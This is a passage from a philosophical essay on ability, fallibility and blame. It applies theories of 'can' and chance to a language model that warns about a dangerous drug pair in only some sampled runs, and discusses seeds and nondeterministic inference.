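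Santorio, in *Ability as Dependence Modality*, starts from a similar observation. If Ava has never thrown a dart before, it sounds wrong to say that she is able to hit the target on this throw, and just as wrong to say that she is not able to. Santorio argues that this is because both statements assume the result depends on Ava herself, for example on her skill, and not on luck or outside help. In another of his cases, Ben is a mediocre player whose friend Camille, a magician, will steer his dart to the target as soon as it leaves his hand, so he cannot miss. Yet on one natural reading, "Ben is able to hit the target" isn't true, because his own throwing has nothing to do with the result. So a guaranteed success may be no better evidence of ability than a lucky one.

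Mandelkern objects to the view that ability claims presuppose control. Suppose Liam has never missed a rent payment, and someone asks how likely he is to miss another. The question seems confused, and if we must answer, the answer is zero. If ability claims presupposed control, asking how likely it is that Susie is able to hit the bull's-eye should seem confused in the same way, but it doesn't. If we ignore the presupposition, the claim means only that a hit is possible, and the answer should be about 100 per cent. Boylan's idea that a hit settles the matter afterwards suggests a better reply. The 0.1 per cent could be the chance that "she was able to" will turn out to be true.

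The two sides are closer than the dispute suggests. Mandelkern accepts that general abilities very plausibly involve control, and that we may often need to know someone has control before we are entitled to say she can do something. He denies only that control is part of what it means to be able to do something on a particular occasion.

### A dart machine and a random translator

In *Santorio on being neither able nor unable*, Wolfgang Schwarz defends the existential analysis by separating two senses of "able". His example is Maisy, who does not know the combination of a safe and has little time to try different ones. If we urgently need what is inside and ask whether anyone is able to open it, Maisy should say no. But she is able to open it in a weaker sense, since she can turn the dial to any number, including the right ones. Schwarz holds that only the stronger sense excludes luck, because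 it requires knowing what to do. He would therefore say that a bad player with a magician's help is able to hit the bull's-eye, provided she knows of the magician's plan.

The weaker sense requires almost no control. In *Ability, control, and chance*, Schwarz (2021) says that he can beat the chess champion Magnus Carlsen, because he only needs to move the pieces in a certain way. He then tests this view on a machine that fires a dart when someone presses a button. In the first version, a pseudo-random generator sets the dart's direction based on details of the machine's present state. Suppose we know that the dart would hit the bull's-eye if Bob pressed the button now. Schwarz thinks that Bob can hit the bull's-eye, even though the dart would almost always miss if the machine's state were slightly different.

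In the second version, the direction is truly random, and Bob does not press the button. The existential analysis still implies that he was able to hit the bull's-eye, since he hits it in some accessible world. Schwarz worries that this is wrong, because Maisy could have dialled numbers that *would* have opened the safe, whereas Bob could only have done something that *might* have produced a hit and probably would not have.

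Schwarz next removes Bob, so that nobody's knowledge can affect the answer. The machine fires by itself once a minute, and the next dart will in fact miss. Schwarz is somewhat tempted to say that the machine was able to hit the bull's-eye with that dart, but he suspects that this is because a random choice of direction resembles a decision. If the machine's aim is fixed and random gusts of wind determine where the dart lands, he is not sure what to say.

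Schwarz's most extreme example is a computer program that takes in a text and puts out a random string of symbols. Given *War and Peace* in Russian, one of its possible outputs is an excellent English translation, so the existential analysis seems to imply that the program can translate the novel. An English version has about three million characters, so with thirty symbols available, the chance of producing any particular translation is roughly one in 10 to the power of 4.4 million. Quantum mechanics likewise allows a tiny chance that someone who tries to jump will rise thirty metres, but few people would conclude that we are able to jump that high. Schwarz notices that a tiny chance of failure, however, does not rule out an ability. There is also a tiny chance that we would not leave the ground at all, but nobody infers that we are unable to jump ten centimetres.

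One possible solution is to exclude worlds that contain *quasi-miracles*, David Lewis's term for events that are both remarkable and very improbable. The program then couldn't translate *War and Peace*, and the dart machine couldn't hit the bull's-eye. But the machine could still hit an unremarkable spot of the same size on the wall, and the program could still produce any particular string of gibberish, although these results are just as improbable. Schwarz doubts that this is an improvement, because it is unclear why the machine could hit that spot but not the bull's-eye. The proposal also needs a cut-off for "very improbable", which brings back the problem of setting a threshold.

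The translation example has a flaw that the dart machine does not share, which is that the program's output has no connection with its input. If it did print an English *War and Peace*, it would have been just as likely to do so after receiving a Russian cookbook. It would have produced a translation, but arguably without translating anything. Someone can therefore accept the success principle and still deny that the program was able to translate the novel, even in the run that got every word right.

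### One warning in a thousand runs

Suppose the pharmacist's AI system warned about methotrexate and ibuprofen in one run out of a thousand, instead of seven out of ten. In ordinary English, we can ask whether such a system was able to give the warning. Santorio mentions algorithms that are able to approximate the solutions of equations. Mandelkern discusses a lift that has a 70 per cent chance of carrying three thousand pounds if someone loads it. He says there is a 70 per cent chance that the lift is able to carry that weight, and that the person who loads it does the trying. Here the pharmacist does the trying, by running the list.

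The success principle implies that the system was able to warn her in the run where it did. As with the random translator, this assumes that the warning had something to do with the two drugs.

The principle is only that success implies ability, so it doesn't settle whether the system was able to warn her in the other 999 runs. The existential analysis implies that it was able to in all of them, since a warning was compatible with the model and the list every time. The simple conditional analysis implies that it was able to in only one run, because in the others she tried and no warning came. Defenders of control would say that it was never able to, even in the run where it did warn her.

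The draws usually come from a pseudo-random generator, as in Schwarz's first dart machine, but this makes little difference. The pharmacist could have obtained the warning in any run by setting the right starting value, much as Maisy could have opened the safe by dialling the right numbers. But the pharmacist had no way of knowing which value to set.

To call the 999 misses lapses, she would need to show that the system had the ability in those runs too. Only the existential analysis implies that it did, and it implies the same of a program that prints random symbols, because in some accessible world that program prints the same warning. It also implies that Susie was able to hit the bull's-eye on each of her 999 missed throws, and nobody would blame her for those.

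## Two golfers of different skill

Most abilities are more reliable than Susie's, which produces one bull's-eye in a thousand attempts, but can still fail. To compare such abilities, Storrs-Fox introduces Bennett, a professional golfer who faces the same short putt as Austin. Both can hole it, but Bennett's ability is less liable to fail. Storrs-Fox calls this liability *fallibility*. An infallible ability would never fail, and perhaps nobody has one.

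The difference may matter for blame. If people are responsible only when they could have done otherwise, we should also ask how fallible that ability can be. Storrs-Fox suggests that people may be less responsible the more fallible their ability to do otherwise was.

Suppose Austin would hole the putt 60 per cent of the time and Bennett 98 per cent. It is hard to decide which successes and failures these percentages should include. We would need to decide this before saying that the difference between the golfers consists in their percentages, or that anyone with a high enough percentage has the ability.

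### Success in enough situations

Jaster (2020), in *Agents’ Abilities*, develops this idea in detail. According to her *success view*, someone has the ability to do a thing if and only if, among the relevant possible situations where she intends to do it, she succeeds in a large enough share. Jaster calls this share the modal success rate:

modal success rate = relevant situations in which she intends to do it and does it ÷ relevant situations in which she intends to do it

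A modal success rate differs from a track record, which covers only what has actually happened. A golfer who has tried two short putts in her life and holed both has a perfect track record, but her modal success rate may be poor. The track record is evidence for the modal rate, which the ability depends on.

The success view combines elements of both analyses in the last section. It connects what people intend with what they do, as the conditional analysis does. It also involves possible situations that share certain facts with the actual one, as the existential analysis does. But the existential analysis requires only one success, while Jaster usually requires many more.

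How many more depends on the context. Among friends, holing 60 per cent may be enough to say "Austin can hole that". A captain choosing someone for the deciding putt in a match might say that he can't. So a golfer can have the ability without being as reliable as Bennett, but Jaster sets no fixed minimum.

One ability can be better than another in quality as well as reliability. Two pianists may both get through a piece every time, but one may play it beautifully and the other badly. Jaster therefore offers a simple model in which the degree of an ability is a weighted sum of reliability and quality, with weights that depend on what matters in the context. A warning about methotrexate can also be precise or vague, and a hit rate does not measure that difference.

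The choice of relevant situations explains the difference between general and specific abilities. Jaster's example is Fred, who is good at handstands but has a broken arm. We judge his general ability by situations in which he has his actual muscles and sense of balance, whatever the state of his arm, and he succeeds in enough of them. We judge his specific ability only by situations in which his arm is broken, and he rarely if ever succeeds in those.

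If determinism is true and we hold every fact fixed, only the actual situation is left, so anyone who tries has a success rate of either 0 or 1. Jaster calls an ability in this sense a *particular ability*. Austin lacked the particular ability to hole the putt he missed, and Susie had the particular ability to hit the bull's-eye on the throw that hit it. Holding fewer facts fixed can reverse both verdicts, so people who disagree about Austin or Susie may be holding different facts fixed.

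It is unclear whether a language model intends anything, but Jaster also covers abilities that need no intention, such as hearing, digesting, or reading a street sign without meaning to. For these, she counts situations that contain a suitable trigger, such as a sound, some food or a sign. A toaster has the ability to toast bread because its designers built it to respond to bread by toasting it. For a system that reviews prescriptions, the obvious trigger is a list that includes a dangerous pair of drugs.

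### The answer on the drive home

Michael Smith (2003), in *Rational Capacities*, holds that people who have a capacity but fail to exercise it are responsible for the failure, while people who lack the capacity are not. He therefore needs a way to tell an unexercised capacity from a missing one, and he uses a pattern of possibilities to do this.

*Rational Capacity as a Condition on Blame* (Hieronymi 2007) sets out Smith's main example. During a complicated philosophical argument, someone asks John a crucial question. There is a good answer, but John doesn't think of it. In one version, he goes home and learns the answer from papers on the topic. Smith calls this man Ignorant John. In another version, the answer occurs to John while he is driving home, and he thinks "Oh dear! Of course!" This is Blanking John. Neither man had an answer during the conversation, but it seems that Blanking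 John could have thought of it and Ignorant John could not.

One explanation is that less would have to change for Blanking John to think of the answer than for Ignorant John. Smith rejects this. If Blanking John went blank because a scientist had tampered with his brain, removing the scientist might be a bigger change than removing Ignorant John's ignorance.

Comparing only the two men's brains does not help either. In a third version, Fluky John also thinks of the answer without reading anything, but he has no idea why it occurred to him. A tiny change in Ignorant John's brain might be enough to produce such a fluke, even though a fluke is not a sign of capacity.

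Smith concludes that capacities show up in "whole rafts of possibilities", never in just one. We should imagine asking John many similar questions that vary in wording, timing and perhaps exact content. Blanking John would answer them correctly, while Ignorant John and Fluky John would keep failing. Smith adds that the correct answers must have a common explanation in how John's mind works. If a separate mechanism produced the answer to each wording, John would give all the right answers and still lack the capacity.

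This is a more demanding test than running the pharmacist's list ten times, which changes only the random draw. Seven warnings in those ten runs might come from a stored response to one familiar pair of drugs. The evidence of a capacity would be stronger if the model also gave warnings when the list was longer, or when it had naproxen, a painkiller with a similar effect on methotrexate, in place of ibuprofen.

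Someone who has a capacity can get the right result without using it. Cohen and Handfield, in *Rational Capacities, Resolve, and Weakness of Will*, imagine a man who has trained for years to recite pi to 167 decimal places in a contest. On the day, his benefactor worries that he will fail and secretly controls the man's vocal cords through a brain implant. The man recites every digit correctly, but his capacity does not produce the recital.

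Hieronymi thinks Smith may well be right about the difference between the Johns, but doubts that it decides who is open to blame. Blanking John answers in many similar situations, which shows that he might well have answered, but not that answering was up to him. She gives the example of having a heart attack. There may be many similar situations in which she does not have one, thanks to the structure of her cardiovascular system, but it doesn't follow that she could control whether she had it.

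According to Smith, the explanation of a culpable failure eventually ends at the fact that the person blanked, and only brain science could explain more. Hieronymi replies that a person has no way to avoid a failure that is both improbable and inexplicable. If blame is a kind of punishment, it seems cruel to impose it for such a failure.

She also considers a different idea of blame, as a response to how little regard someone has shown for other people. A high success rate may then count in the person's favour. If someone forms an offensive belief that they would not have formed in most similar situations, we would probably hold it against them less than if they would form it again and again, because we learn less about them from a slip. So the pattern that Smith uses to show that a failure was culpable could also be a reason to blame the person less.

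### Emma, who sometimes fails to try

Jaster counts only situations in which the person intends to act, and a simpler version of the view counts only those in which she tries. Storrs-Fox argues that both versions leave out some failures that matter. He imagines Emma, who has no aversion to red sugar balls and always takes one if she tries. But trying depends on a long sequence of small mental steps, and sometimes an error early in the sequence distracts her, so she doesn't try.

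Suppose this happens in 5 situations out of 100, and in the other 95 Emma tries to take a ball and succeeds. Her success rate when she tries is 100%, so her ability should be infallible. Yet she fails to take a ball in 5 of the 100 situations, without having decided against it.

Storrs-Fox calls this the *graded obstruction problem*. For Celia, whose aversion stops her from trying at all, the usual repair is to exclude situations in which she tries, because they are unrealistic. This doesn't work for Emma. If we exclude every situation in which she tries, she comes out totally unable to take a ball, and if we include any of them, she comes out infallible. (In *Abilities despite phobias?*, Schwarz doubts that phobias reduce abilities, partly because they come in degrees. That might be a problem for Celia's case, but Emma has no phobia.)

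Counting situations in which Emma intends or decides to take a ball doesn't help, because an error can come before those steps too. Jaster accepts that the ability to form an intention can be unreliable, and tentatively suggests measuring that ability by how often people form the intention when they have overriding reason to. Storrs-Fox objects that he might have overriding reason to eat his spinach and still not intend to, just because he dislikes it. Or he might normally have no trouble forming the intention, but fail under pressure when the reason is overriding. In both cases, the test would make his ability look worse than it is.

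His own account starts from successes. If Austin and Bennett both hole the putt, Austin was luckier, because he could more easily have missed. Storrs-Fox calls an action *fragile* to the extent that it is lucky in this way. To measure the fragility of a success, we take the situations close to it, meaning those that could easily have happened, and remove any in which the person deliberately does not do the thing. Then:

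fragility = close situations in which she unintentionally fails to do it ÷ all remaining close situations

Suppose that in 100 close situations, Bennett holes the putt in 90, misses by accident in 2 and misses on purpose in 8 to make Austin feel better. The deliberate misses do not reflect a lack of ability, so we remove them. His fragility is then 2 ÷ 92, or about 0.02. For Emma, we keep the 5 situations in which she is distracted, because people can fail unintentionally without having tried. Her fragility is 5 ÷ 100, or 0.05, which matches how often she fails.

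The fallibility of an ability is then the fragility of the *least* fragile success in any realistic situation. Storrs-Fox uses another golf example to explain why he takes the lowest value. Suppose Austin can usually hole the putt with an ordinary stroke, and then learns a trick shot that rarely works. If we averaged the fragility of the two shots, learning the trick shot would make his ability to hole the putt more fallible, even though he can still use the ordinary stroke.

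Storrs-Fox leaves open exactly which situations are realistic and which are close. He thinks both depend on context, and that we may have to rely on our judgments about abilities to decide. Using the lowest value makes this gap more serious. If the realistic situations include one where a friend reminds Emma about the sugar balls, her least fragile success may be almost certain. Her ability would then be nearly infallible, however often she gets distracted when nobody reminds her.

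### Checking and noticing

The same problem can arise with a system that reviews prescriptions. Suppose it can flag a dangerous pair of drugs only if it checks the list for interactions and then notices the pair. Then:

chance of flagging = chance of checking × chance of noticing once checking

One system, which I will call the half-checking system, checks in half of its runs and always notices the pair when it checks, so its chance of flagging is 0.5 × 1.0 = 0.5. Another, the half-noticing system, checks in every run but notices the pair only half the time, so its chance is 1.0 × 0.5 = 0.5. Counting their warnings would not distinguish them, because both have the same chance of flagging.

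If checking corresponds to trying, the success rate is 100 per cent for the half-checking system and 50 per cent for the half-noticing system. The half-checking system is like a much more easily distracted Emma. But if we count every run in which the list contains a dangerous pair, as Jaster does for abilities that need no intention, both systems have a success rate of 50 per cent. Storrs-Fox's measure also gives 0.5 for both, assuming that no failure to check is deliberate.

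That assumption can fail for people. Suppose that in 100 close situations a human reviewer flags the pair in 50, forgets to check in 25 and decides not to bother in 25. If we exclude the deliberate omissions, the fragility of her success is 25 ÷ 75, or one third. Her ability is less fallible than either system's, although she gives no more warnings than they do.

The pharmacist can find out which system she has by telling it to check every pair of drugs. If the system always follows the instruction, the one that used to check only half the time will flag the danger every time, while the one that notices the danger in only half of its checks will still flag it half the time. The repeated allergy list in *RxEval* was a similar experiment.

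A person who behaved like the half-checking system would often deserve more blame. A mechanic who never looks at the brakes seems worse than one who looks carefully and misses a crack. We can usually choose whether to look, but we have less control over what we notice, and someone who doesn't look may not care much about the passengers.

These reasons apply only if the failure to look was a choice or showed what the person cared about. Emma did not choose to be distracted, and her distraction did not show what she cared about. Looking is easy, but that doesn't settle the matter either. Storrs-Fox (2025), in *Inability, fallibility, and the positive case for PAP*, points out that effort and fallibility differ. Aiming a dart at the bull's-eye takes little effort but often fails, while cooking a three-course meal takes a lot of effort but may rarely fail.

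He also describes a driver called Krishani, whose coffee someone has secretly spiked with a drug that slows reactions. When a pedestrian runs in front of her car, she is still able to avoid him, but her ability is slightly more fallible than usual. Many slightly different sequences of mental steps could make her brake, and she has little control over which one occurs. The drug slows only a few of them, but one of those occurs, and she hits the pedestrian. Storrs-Fox thinks Krishani could have avoided the pedestrian but is not responsible for hitting him. He adds that the drug could have had this effect by preventing her from trying.

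Fallibility alone is not an excuse, though. Storrs-Fox compares two women whose seizures make them slightly less able to avoid hitting a man called Ed. Adelle's seizure causes her to hit him with a crowbar. Amelie hits him of her own accord, not because of her seizure. Their abilities were equally fallible, yet only Amelie is responsible. So we need to know what caused the particular failure, and we can't learn that from a failure rate.

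This conflicts less than it seems to with Smith's claim that people are responsible for failing to exercise a capacity they have. Smith also excuses people when something else, such as self-hatred they can't get rid of, explains the failure, and he could say the same about the drug. Emma's case is harder, because only ordinary mental error gets in her way. Smith would treat this as blanking, for which people can be responsible. Storrs-Fox proposes that people are not responsible for what they do or fail to do when it doesn't reflect what they care about, so he would presumably excuse her. His examples may be persuasive partly because they involve drugs, seizures and injuries, which we already accept as excuses.

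When a language model samples its answers, the same kind of random draw can determine whether a run checks the list and whether it detects the pair. So I see no reason to place more blame on the system that checks the list only half the time just because its failures come earlier. But that system is easier to fix, so a pharmacist who knows that one extra instruction would double its hit rate has little excuse for leaving it out.

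### Which situations count

Suppose the pharmacist's system flags the two drugs in 70 per cent of runs on one list. If the model, the list, the computing conditions and the starting value of the random number generator are all fixed, the rate is either 0 or 100 per cent. If only the starting value varies, the rate is 70 per cent. If the list varies too, the rate could be almost anything.

For example, the model might flag the pair 95 per cent of the time when the two drugs are next to each other on the list and 45 per cent of the time when they are far apart. In a clinic with equal numbers of both kinds of list, the overall rate is 70 per cent. In a clinic where the drugs are next to each other on nine lists out of ten, it is 90 per cent. If we require 80 per cent for capacity, the same model has the capacity only in the second clinic.

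Jaster accepts results like this for specific abilities. For example, a child who can't work most lighters has the specific ability to light a firecracker if she is holding an unusually easy one, but she lacks the general ability. Smith's test also depends on which situations we include. He asks whether John could answer similar questions, but does not say how similar they must be. If the questions are different enough, even Blanking John will start to fail.

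We also have to decide how much each situation counts. Jaster notes that someone can try to jump in infinitely many situations, since even the length of her hair can vary continuously, and can succeed in infinitely many of them, so we can't just divide one number by the other. Jaster thinks a mathematical measure of similarity between situations could solve this, but she does not provide one.

This problem does not arise for repeated runs on one list, because the sampling procedure gives every possible answer a probability. But it gives no probabilities to the lists, so we have to choose how to weight them. We could weight them by how often a clinic sees them, which would show how useful the system is there. Or we could give rare and common drug combinations equal weight, which might better test whether the system can recognise dangerous pairs in general. A system that recognises only the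 most common pairs could score 90 per cent on the first measure and 20 per cent on the second.

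## The same choice replayed many times

A pharmacist can run the same list through a model as often as she likes. In "Free Will Remains a Mystery" (2000), the philosopher Peter van Inwagen imagined God rerunning a human choice, which no person can do. Alice must either lie or tell the truth, and nothing in the world beforehand, including her own state of mind, settles which she will do. After she chooses, God returns the universe to exactly its state just before the choice and lets events run forward again, repeating this a thousand times.

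*Van Inwagen's Libertarianism* (2012) quotes van Inwagen's figures for how often Alice tells the truth and how often she lies in the simplest case. After a hundred replays, she has told the truth 53 times and lied 48 times, and after a thousand, 493 and 508 times. (Each pair adds up to one more than the number of replays, presumably because he counts the original choice.) Van Inwagen thinks that as the ratio settles, we will become convinced that what Alice does in the next replay is a matter of chance. The next replay starts from the same state as her original choice, so the original choice must have been a matter of chance too.

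This is a problem for libertarians, who believe that we have free will and that it is incompatible with determinism. They need some choices to be undetermined, but the argument implies that undetermined choices are not free. Van Inwagen is a libertarian, which is why he calls free will a mystery.

### From a ratio to chance

Buchak, in *Free Acts and Chance*, sets out the argument in three premises:

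- If Alice's choice is undetermined, the share of lies will almost certainly settle to a definite number over many replays.
- If it would settle in this way, her lying had a definite probability before she chose, equal to that share.
- An act that has a definite probability beforehand is not free.

Most critics attack the third premise, but Buchak attacks the first. Van Inwagen seems to rely on the law of large numbers, which explains why the share of heads settles when we keep tossing a coin. The law applies only if each toss has the same probability of heads. Van Inwagen can't assume that Alice has a fixed probability of lying, because he is trying to prove that she has one. Without it, she might lie in the first replay, tell the truth in the next 9, lie in the next 90, tell the truth in the next 900, and so on. The share of lies would be 10 per cent after ten replays, 91 per cent after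 a hundred and about 9 per cent after a thousand, and would never settle.

This reply helps libertarians only if free choices have no probabilities, and Buchak thinks physics does not rule this out. It does not help with a language model, because the sampling procedure gives every answer a probability. If a model cannot be free or responsible in a single run, the reason must lie in the third premise.

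Van Inwagen supports that premise with an argument about promises. Suppose I know that it is undetermined whether I will keep a friend's secret, and that there is a substantial chance I will tell. Then I am in no position to promise to keep it. But van Inwagen thinks that if I were able to keep it, I could promise to. So I am not able to keep it, and by the same reasoning Alice was not able to choose either way.

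The weak step in van Inwagen's argument is the inference from being able to do something to being in a position to promise to do it. Austin seems to have been able to hole his short putt, but he would have been unwise to promise that he would. A promise requires confidence of success, and a fallible ability may not give enough of it. The argument will persuade people who already think that ability requires control, as Kenny did about cards and darts.

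In *Why Free Will Remains a Mystery*, Shabo summarises another objection, from Laura Ekstrom, that "chance" has more than one meaning here. In one sense, an event is a matter of chance if its probability beforehand was less than 1. Undetermined choices are then matters of chance, but it begs the question to say that they cannot be free. In another sense, an event is a matter of chance if it happens unpredictably and without intention or purpose. Such events may well be unfree, but Alice could have planned her lie even if it was undetermined.

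Shabo answers with an argument that doesn't use the word. A machine called the Randomizer lights either a red or a white lamp when someone turns its key, and quantum events inside it give each colour a probability of 0.5. When Clara turns the key, it is up to her that a lamp lights, but not which one. Suppose her decision to turn the key was also undetermined, with a probability of 0.5. Shabo challenges libertarians to say what makes the decision up to her when the colour is not. The fact that she decided is not enough, since a person can make a choice without having any choice about which one to make.

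### Luck and blame

Alfred Mele has pressed a related objection that needs no replays. In this version, Alice lies in our world but tells the truth in another possible world with the same laws and the same past up to the moment of her choice. As Hartman describes the objection in *Counterfactuals of Freedom and the Luck Objection to Libertarianism*, her character, beliefs and desires are the same in both worlds, so nothing about her explains why she lies in one and not the other. The difference looks like luck. It then seems unfair to blame the Alice who lied, since she differs from the blameless one only because things went badly at the last moment.

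Defenders of blame can point out that Alice's lie still has an explanation. She lied, say, to avoid trouble. That motive doesn't explain why she lied *rather than* telling the truth, but blame may not require such an explanation. We blame her for lying knowingly and for a bad reason, and she did that only in the world where she lied.

This defence works less well for an oversight. No bad reason explains why a run misses the methotrexate, or why a tired pharmacist overlooks it. An oversight is also unpredictable and unintended, so it is a matter of chance in both of Ekstrom's senses, which counts further against blame.

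Some libertarians reply that Alice herself, and not just events inside her, causes the choice. They call this agent causation. Hartman quotes Timothy O'Connor, who asks where the luck could be if the agent herself is "literally" generating the outcome. In a 2004 paper, van Inwagen answers by replaying the agent causation as well. In his example, a woman called Marie agent-causes the crucial event in her brain in 30 per cent of the replays and not in the rest. Hartman thinks this leaves the two sides with conflicting intuitions about whether the choice is too chancy to be free.

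Robert Kane wanted a libertarian theory without special causes of this kind. In *Free Will*, Kane recalls that when he began work in the 1960s, the unstated assumption was that anyone with scientific leanings should be a compatibilist, someone who thinks free will and determinism can both be real. His best-known example is a businesswoman who sees an assault in an alley on her way to an important meeting. She wants to help and to get to the meeting, and Kane suggests that she is trying to do both. The conflict makes it undetermined which effort will succeed. Whichever does, she has done something she was trying to do, for her own reasons. Kane compares her to a man who swings his arm at a glass table top and breaks it. Even if it was undetermined whether the glass would break, he can't excuse himself by saying that chance broke it.

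The proposal explains how someone can be responsible for an undetermined result, although one may doubt that people often try to do two incompatible things at once, and critics can still ask why one effort succeeded rather than the other. The explanation covers only results that the person was trying to bring about. Nobody tries to overlook a dangerous drug combination, so an oversight is more like failing to break the glass.

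A different reply is that the probabilities reflect Alice's own character. If she lies in 30 per cent of the replays, this is because of how much she cares about honesty, and a more honest woman would lie in 2 per cent. Sekatskaya and Schurz develop a similar view in *Alternative Possibilities and the Meaning of 'Can'*. They require a free action to cohere with the agent's "personality frame", and hold that this solves the problem of luck even if the world is undetermined. *The Disutility of Indeterminism*, a 2025 commentary on work by Henry Potter and Kevin Mitchell, is more sceptical that indeterminism can add anything. It argues that a choice is a person's own when we can trace it to her character, wants and deliberation, and that an ability to choose otherwise while all of these stayed the same would only separate her from her choice.

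Requiring an action to cohere with the agent's character rules out some lucky actions, such as a sudden act of cruelty by a gentle person. But if Alice is torn, lying and telling the truth may both cohere with her character, and coherence then doesn't explain why she lies in one replay and tells the truth in the other. The reply is better at showing that we can hold her 30 per cent chance of lying against her. Then the Alice who told the truth has the same fault, since she was just as likely to lie.

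Compatibilists may need an answer as well. In *Compatibilism, Indeterminism, and Chance* (2018), Penelope Mackie observes that many of them are agnostic about determinism but have no doubt that we have free will. They must therefore hold that we would have it even if determinism were false, and explain why the extra luck would not undermine it. A compatibilist who bases responsibility on acting from one's own reasons could say that a little chance leaves the connection between reasons and action mostly intact. She would then have to say how much chance is too much, the same question Storrs-Fox raises about fallibility.

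### Replaying a language model

Rerunning a language model on the same text is close to the replay that van Inwagen imagined God carrying out. The weights, which are the numbers the model learned in training, do not change between runs, and earlier runs do not affect later ones unless someone adds them to the input. The pharmacist's ten runs therefore start from the same state, except for the state of the pseudo-random generator that supplies the draws.

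The starting value of the generator is called a seed. Hydari and Iqbal show why fixing the seed determines the whole answer when everything else is the same. Two copies of a model with the same weights, text so far, computing conditions and generator state compute the same probabilities and receive the same draw, so they select the same token. Each adds that token to its text, and both generators move to the same next state, so the copies also select the same token at every later step. If the generator counts as part of the state of the world, a true replay of the fourth run misses the methotrexate every time.

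Setting the temperature to zero does not guarantee the same agreement, since rounding errors vary with the order of addition. In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab argued that "the primary reason" nearly all such services give varying answers is that the size of each batch of requests depends on how busy the server is (quoted in Willison, 2025). Most of the routines give exactly the same result if they receive exactly the same batch, so the lab argued that a common explanation for the changing order, that processors working in parallel finish unpredictably, was not the main cause.

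The lab rewrote the routines so that batch size no longer affects the order of addition. Morph's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2026) reports that 1,000 identical runs produced 80 different outputs before this kind of change and only one after it, with about 34 per cent computing overhead for full determinism. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how another group built the same fix into widely used software for running models. More precise arithmetic also helps. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) tested models at temperature zero on twelve combinations of hardware and batch size, and found that storing numbers in 32 bits instead of the common 16 almost removed the variation in scores.

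Rounding can also matter when sampling is on. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that rounding shifts token probabilities noticeably when they lie between 0.2 and 0.8, and hardly at all when they are close to 0 or 1. If the draw falls near the boundary between two tokens, a small shift can change which one the program selects, even with the same seed. So another user's request, reaching the same server at the same time, could in principle affect whether the pharmacist gets her warning.

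### A draw that the seed has already fixed

Van Inwagen's Alice could really have chosen either option, whereas the seed determined the result of the fourth run before it began. Someone might conclude that the fourth run never had a 70 per cent chance of producing a warning, and that the model was never able to give one in that run.

Eagle (2011), in *Deterministic Chance*, gives a reason to resist this. He points out that we seem to contradict ourselves if we say that a coin can land heads but has no chance of doing so, or that it has some chance of landing heads but can't. The simplest explanation is a principle that connects the two ideas:

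the chance that X does something is above zero if and only if X can do it

Eagle admits this is a simplification, since his examples concern what a coin can do in general when someone tosses it. But if the principle is roughly right, anyone who thinks people in a deterministic world can do things they don't do has a reason to think such a world can also contain chances.

Eagle argues that a deterministic world can still contain chances, because "can" and "chance" both depend on context. Given its shape and an ordinary toss, a coin can land heads and has some chance of doing so. Given the exact force of this toss and the position of every molecule of air, perhaps it can't land heads, but then it has no chance of landing heads either. Someone might object that probability only measures our ignorance in such a world, since anyone who knew its whole past and its laws could work out its future.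 On Eagle's view, the mistake is to combine the claim that the coin has a chance of landing heads, which is true in the first context, with the claim that it can't, which belongs to the second.

The same goes for the fourth run. Given only the model and the list, it could have produced a warning, with a 70 per cent chance of doing so. Given the seed as well, a warning was impossible and its chance was zero. Anyone who excuses the miss because of the seed must also say that the successful runs could not have failed, and that no run had a 70 per cent chance of producing a warning.

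Hartman discusses a theological view that has a similar effect on Alice. Molinists, named after the sixteenth-century Jesuit Luis de Molina, believe there is a fact about what Alice would freely do in exactly her situation. If so, she does the same thing in every replay, and the impression of chance should disappear. Hartman argues that it returns if we imagine a bank of screens showing situations that differ from hers only in some irrelevant detail, such as the swerve of a speck of dust before the Big Bang. She lies on some screens and tells the truth on others. Similarly, the pharmacist would get the same answer 726 times in a row with a fixed seed, but if each screen used a different seed, about 70 per cent would show warnings. The comparison is imperfect because the seed affects the answer, while the dust has no effect on Alice. Still, the seed is like the dust in being irrelevant to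 the question, since it has nothing to do with methotrexate.

It would be odd if blame depended much on whether the draw is truly random. An engineer could replace the pseudo-random generator with a quantum device like the one in the Randomizer. The future of each run would then be open in the way libertarians require, but the model would still warn about the same lists just as often. The seed also gives no one a practical reason to expect a miss. We can see in advance that a tennis player has no racquet, but we can generally learn that a particular seed leads to a miss only by running the model with it.

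But Eagle's principle cannot show that the model has the kind of capacity that matters for blame. He says he doesn't mean ability in a "thick" sense, or in a sense that applies only to agents. In his sense, a coin can land heads, and a program that prints random symbols can print a warning. The principle only removes one argument that the model lacked the capacity.

### Does the draw belong to the model?

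Some causes of failure are clearly outside a model. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, gave Qwen3-8B, a small model, 1,319 school mathematics problems and varied only the length at which the software cut off its answers. The model scored 0.08 per cent with a limit of eight tokens and 93.18 per cent with a limit of 1,024. It could do the mathematics, but the shorter limit kept it from finishing, as illness keeps Nadal from serving. Any complaint should go to whoever set the limit.

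If the random draw is an outside circumstance of this sort, the three missed warnings are not lapses. At the first token, the model computes the same probabilities in all ten runs, and something else picks the token. The model would then be excused for a miss that followed a bad pick, but it would also get only part of the credit for a warning that followed a good one. Only the 70 per cent probability belongs to the model itself, and it was the same in the runs that went well.

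This view has some merit, because the generator contains no information about drugs. Replacing it with another good one would leave the hit rate unchanged, while replacing the weights could change it completely. But the draw differs from Verma's limit, which cut off almost every answer however good the model's calculations were. A draw can lead to a miss only if the model has given some probability to answers that leave out the warning.

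The draw is also hard to separate from what the model does next. In the simplified example from the first section, the answer turned to doses with probability 0.4 and then returned to the dangerous pair with probability 0.25, which left a miss rate of 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.3. Suppose a better model turns to doses just as often but returns with probability 0.9. Its miss rate is only 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04. Recovering from an unlucky start depends on the weights, so we can't attribute the whole miss to the first draw.

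On the opposite view, we are judging the whole system, including its generator. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) treats variability as central to how such systems think, and its title calls variability the "heartbeat" of artificial cognition. In *Indeterminism in Large Language Models*, Karelin, Nakajima and colleagues suggest that the unpredictability caused by rounding may help to make language models lifelike. They also propose that randomness plays no constructive part if we can remove it without affecting the system's behaviour. By that test, the unpredictability from rounding seems to play no constructive part, since Thinking Machines Lab removed it from Qwen3-8B and still had a working model. Removing sampling, however, would change the behaviour of the model in the simplified example, which would then warn either every time or never.

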